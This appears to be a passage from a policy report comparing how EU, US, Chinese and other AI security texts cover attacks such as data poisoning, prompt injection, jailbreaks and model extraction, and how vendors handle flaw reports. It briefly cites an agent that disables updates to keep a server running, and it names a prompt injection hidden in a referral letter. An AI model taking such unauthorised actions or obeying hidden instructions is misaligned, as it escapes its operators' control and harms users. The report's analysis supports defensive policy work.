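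Article 15 of the EU AI Act shows most clearly how a document's date affects its coverage. The 2021 proposal, as quoted by ENISA, named data poisoning, adversarial examples and model flaws, and required measures to "prevent and control for" them. By 2024 the EU had added model poisoning and confidentiality attacks, along with duties to detect, respond to and resolve attacks, while the legal form and the products covered had hardly changed. But time alone doesn't guarantee coverage. The final article doesn't name indirect prompt injection, although researchers had demonstrated it more than a year before the EU adopted the Act.

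Whether accidents count depends mostly on what a document means by "security". CSA excludes them, while the five-country guidance includes an agent that disables updates to keep a server running. Both cover attackers, so the wider meaning added accidents without displacing attacks. The wider meaning is also welcome because, according to ENISA, human oversight can reveal odd behaviour caused by an attack, and records of where data came from help against poisoning. The Chinese standard is less encouraging, since most of it concerns content.

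Drafters may also require a process because no one can guarantee a result. NIST's control SI-7 requires tools that detect changes to stored files, which software can do reliably. No method reliably stops evasion attacks, though, and Measure 2.7 requires only that organisations evaluate and document the security of their AI systems. In 2023 ENISA expected immature technology to limit what standards could require. One example was a system that keeps learning from the data it receives in use. The provider would have to check that data continuously, which was possible in principle but still a research problem.

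This explanation is also incomplete. The Chinese standard requires a model to refuse at least 95% of the forbidden questions in a test, although no known defence stops every jailbreak. Its drafters could have set a similar pass mark for prompt injection, but they apparently cared more about the content of the model's answers.

### What the comparisons can't separate

Cyber security agencies tend to write guidance, define security narrowly and focus on protecting systems, so an effect of any one of these habits could look like an effect of the others. A statute drafted by a cyber security agency would help to tell them apart, but none of the sixteen texts in the earlier comparison is one. Sixteen texts are also too few to separate the six explanations. Even if each explanation had only two possible values, there would be 64 combinations, and the texts could cover at most a quarter of them.

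A larger study runs into a similar problem. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, measured which words occur close together in official EU, US and Chinese texts from 2023 to 2025. Their measure for two words a and b is normalised pointwise mutual information:

NPMI(a, b) = ln[p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b))] / −ln p(a, b)

Here p(a) is the share of 15-word passages that contain a, and p(a, b) is the share that contain both words. A value of 0 means the words occur together as often as chance would predict, and 1 means they always occur together. "Safety" was most closely linked to "health" in the EU texts (0.52) and to "robustness" in the American ones (0.38). In the Chinese texts, *anquan* was most closely linked to "stability" (0.24).

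Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same vocabulary to regulate different things: a product to certify, a system to optimise, and part of the infrastructure of society. But they compared the English word "safety" with the Chinese word *anquan*, which also means "security". In the EU texts, "safety" and "security" are separate terms, and the link between them was the second strongest (0.32). The differences Guo and Zhang found could reflect what each government protects, what the words mean, or both.

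Drafting records would be better evidence of why coverage varies than further word counts. If a committee's minutes showed that it had considered a pass mark for prompt injection but rejected it because no test was good enough, the lack of proven defences would be the likely cause. If the minutes didn't mention prompt injection, the document's date or the members' expertise would be a more plausible explanation.

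### Gaps that another text fills

Some omissions matter less because another law covers the subject. The Cyber Resilience Act, for example, will require much of the conventional cybersecurity that the draft standard for Article 15 of the AI Act omits. Both laws also address AI-specific attacks. According to Recital 77 of the AI Act, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, a manufacturer's risk assessment under the Cyber Resilience Act should consider vulnerabilities such as data poisoning. A product covered by both laws normally goes through the AI Act's assessment procedure, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025).

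Article 15 of the AI Act doesn't mention availability, but the Cyber Resilience Act's rule on denial-of-service attacks partly fills that gap. The rule helps less against an attack that leaves the service running but multiplies its computing bill, and it won't help at all until the Cyber Resilience Act's main duties start in December 2027.

Other gaps are only differences in vocabulary. ENISA points out that quality standards for ordinary software already deal with "data manipulation", which includes data poisoning. A hospital that follows such a standard may have checks that catch some poisoned records, even if its procedures never use the word "poisoning". A researcher who searches texts for the names of attacks would miss this protection.

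### The case for common requirements

Companies that sell in several countries have to interpret several sets of rules and document their compliance with each. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) describes the friction this causes. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) argue that a similar problem arises within a single country, because without agreed standards each hospital or bank has to work out for itself what counts as secure. This duplicates effort and leads to uneven protection.

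*SCITUS* (2026), a framework that adapts NIST's AI Risk Management Framework for Canada, offers the best evidence that much of this work is avoidable. It maps 127 requirements from five jurisdictions and finds that many are worded differently but serve the same function, so one measure, such as setting up an AI governance committee, can satisfy several of them.

The same finding also supports the reply that, if the differences are mostly in the wording, a good mapping solves the problem and no government has to change its law. But the example, a governance committee, is a measure nearly everyone can agree on, and it doesn't stop an attack that hides an instruction in a referral letter. The texts differ most on particular attacks, where a mapping has fewer matching requirements to connect.

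Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, describe conflicts between EU, US and Chinese rules as irreconcilable. This seems too strong for AI security, because a company that must test for data poisoning in one country and monitor for prompt injection in another can do both. A real conflict is more likely if one government demands access to a model or its logs and another forbids the company to provide it.

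Differences between suppliers also leave gaps. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) found that about 48% of AI vendors that develop models had policies for reporting security flaws that mentioned AI flaws, compared with 17% of other AI vendors. Someone who discovers that a triage assistant obeys hidden instructions may not know whether to tell the assistant's supplier or the developer of the model inside it. The supplier may not know where to forward the report either. A common rule on passing reports along the supply chain would help, without requiring everyone to use the same security measures.

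The strongest argument that the variation matters is that buyers can't compare suppliers' claims. Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, collected 831 measures from 13 frameworks and sorted them into 23 groups. They found that "red teaming" and "risk management" refer to different activities by different people, depending on the framework. Two suppliers can therefore both truthfully say they have red-teamed a product when one hired specialists for a month and the other had two employees briefly try some jailbreaks. According to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), without standard methods, nobody can easily reproduce a developer's results or compare them with the rest of the industry's.

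Developers can train a model to resist the published attacks in a standard test and still leave it open to new ones, so the testers would have to keep changing the attacks and keep some secret. Even so, a hospital would learn more from an imperfect standard test than from two incompatible claims.

### The case for letting texts differ

AI systems face different risks, so a parcel-tracking chatbot doesn't need as much protection as a frontier model. Gekker and colleagues suggest a table that matches protections to the parts of a system. For example, they say spare hardware may be impractical outside critical infrastructure, while isolating software components makes sense almost everywhere. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance, similarly favours modular rules with shared principles over one universal rule.

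This is a reason for requirements to differ between uses, but only a weak reason for them to differ between countries. An attack that hides text in a referral letter works the same way in Lyon as in Boston. National differences are easier to justify when institutions also differ, for example when only one country already has a regulator that inspects hospital software.

Another reason for variety is that nobody yet knows which rules work, so governments should try several. Voluntary texts can change quickly. Singapore's IMDA issued its voluntary framework for AI agents in January 2026, collected feedback from more than 60 companies and published a revised version four months later. The EU, by contrast, needed a new regulation just to postpone the dates in the AI Act.

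However, people learn from experiments only if someone compares the results, and no study in this report has compared how often attacks succeed under different rules. Experiments can also encourage companies to look for the rules that suit them best. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) warns that interpretations of the same law could differ between national sandboxes, where companies test AI systems under a regulator's supervision, and could also differ from the European standards. It warns that companies could exploit these differences.

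The most serious danger is that a law makes a weak defence compulsory. Researchers have broken dozens of defences against adversarial examples, and a law requiring any of them would have made companies pay for protection that didn't work. Rules on fast-moving subjects also date quickly. Kurtz and Krawiecka argue that frameworks for agents start to go out of date before organisations adopt them. Their own paper, published in April 2026, is already partly out of date because it gives August 2026 as the start of the AI Act's main high-risk duties, which the EU postponed in July.

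A law can avoid locking in weak defences by requiring a measured result and leaving the choice of defence open. Gekker and colleagues want standards to specify checkable properties, such as how quickly a monitor detects an attack and how often it raises a false alarm. They criticise vague requirements to "adequately protect" model weights, and the AI Act's rule for the most capable models uses similar wording. Measuring results requires an agreed test, so the fear of locking in weak defences is a good argument against requiring common defences but, if anything, a reason to develop common tests sooner.

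### What already pulls the texts together

Drafters have been reducing the differences by copying from one another. New York took California's wording on model weights, ETSI took most of its standard from the British code, and CEN-CENELEC adapted definitions from a draft ISO/IEC standard. ENISA notes that long-standing agreements let CEN and CENELEC adopt standards from ISO and IEC, their international counterparts. CEN and CENELEC's joint AI committee also decided to base its work on ISO/IEC terminology, which should at least keep European and international definitions close.

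Agencies also cite each other's drafts. IMDA's diagram of the parts of an agent draws on CSA's draft addendum, a framework from Singapore's government technology agency and a guide by Anthropic. Documents such as *SCITUS* and ETSI's mappings connect texts whose drafters didn't coordinate.

Some of the convergence happens outside governments. HackerOne and Bugcrowd, two websites through which companies receive reports of security flaws, have added OWASP's list of language model risks to their reporting categories. Piao and colleagues counted 49 AI vendors whose policies on such platforms didn't address AI but whose reporting forms had a field for AI. Those vendors now receive reports sorted by OWASP's categories, even if their staff don't know the list.

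Texts based on an influential list tend to copy its omissions as well as its good ideas. If the list leaves out attacks that drive up computing costs, they probably will too. Having more standards doesn't necessarily bring agreement either. In 2023 ENISA cited a survey that found more than 250 AI standardisation documents, and saw very little consistency among the organisations producing them.

### What organisations do in practice

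There is little evidence on whether organisations follow these texts, and most of it is indirect. Gekker and colleagues cite a 2025 World Economic Forum report in which 66% of organisations expected AI to affect cybersecurity significantly within a year, but only 37% had a process for checking the security of AI tools before using them. Such checks are among the most common recommendations in the texts. The survey doesn't show which guidance, if any, the 37% used, and it predates the European standard.

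The study of vendors' disclosure policies comes closer to testing one specific requirement, EN 304 223's rule that developers and operators publish a vulnerability disclosure policy. Piao and colleagues took 264 AI vendors from the market research firm Gartner's product lists and searched the vendors' websites and the main reporting platforms. They found no reporting channel at 96 vendors (36%) and only a contact address at another 21. If a contact address alone doesn't count as a policy, about 44% would have failed the requirement. The data run to August 2025, before ETSI adopted the standard, but the British code already contained the same rule.

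Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI flaws at all. The table shows how often their policies accepted or excluded reports of particular attacks.

| Attack | Times accepted | Times excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Adversarial examples | 4 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Inference attacks | 4 | 1 |
| Waste of computing resources | 1 | 1 |

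The numbers are small, but vendors clearly treat jailbreaks differently from model extraction. Google said it excluded jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent fully. OpenAI likewise argued that nobody can fix such problems directly. Vendors seem as reluctant as drafters to promise results they can't deliver. Self-interest may also explain the difference, since a company loses valuable property when someone extracts its model, while a jailbreak may mainly harm other people.

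Vendors were also slow to mention AI flaws in their policies. Researchers published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but no vendor stated that it accepted reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. A vendor whose policy doesn't mention AI flaws may still fix them. The policy for the coding tool Cursor didn't mention them, but its maker fixed a prompt injection flaw that let attackers run their own code.

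Three of the 264 vendors in the study said they followed voluntary commitments such as the G7's code of conduct. The others may follow some of these texts without saying so, and the three may not follow them closely. Outside researchers can see published policies, but not internal tests, private reward programmes or whether logs go unread. Auditors could measure compliance better by checking a sample of companies against a few precise provisions, such as a requirement to record the source of training data.

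Experts don't treat new standards as the first priority either. For *AI Security Priorities*, 14 workshop participants scored possible projects by importance, and seven other experts judged how hard each would be. Security standards missed the top ten for importance and came seventh for cost-effectiveness, which combines importance with the effort required and the amount of work already under way. A library of trusted tools and guidance came first on that score, followed by specifications for rigorous red teaming.

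The panel was small, and much of the agenda concerns US policy. Several authors also work for Irregular, a company that sells red teaming and audits and helped design the method. The paper discloses this conflict, and independent reviewers examined whether it had influenced the recommendations. The top-ranked project is harder to attribute to commercial interest because the library would be open to everyone. The library would also help a developer who has one afternoon to secure a chatbot find the relevant page, whereas another standard could make that page harder to find.
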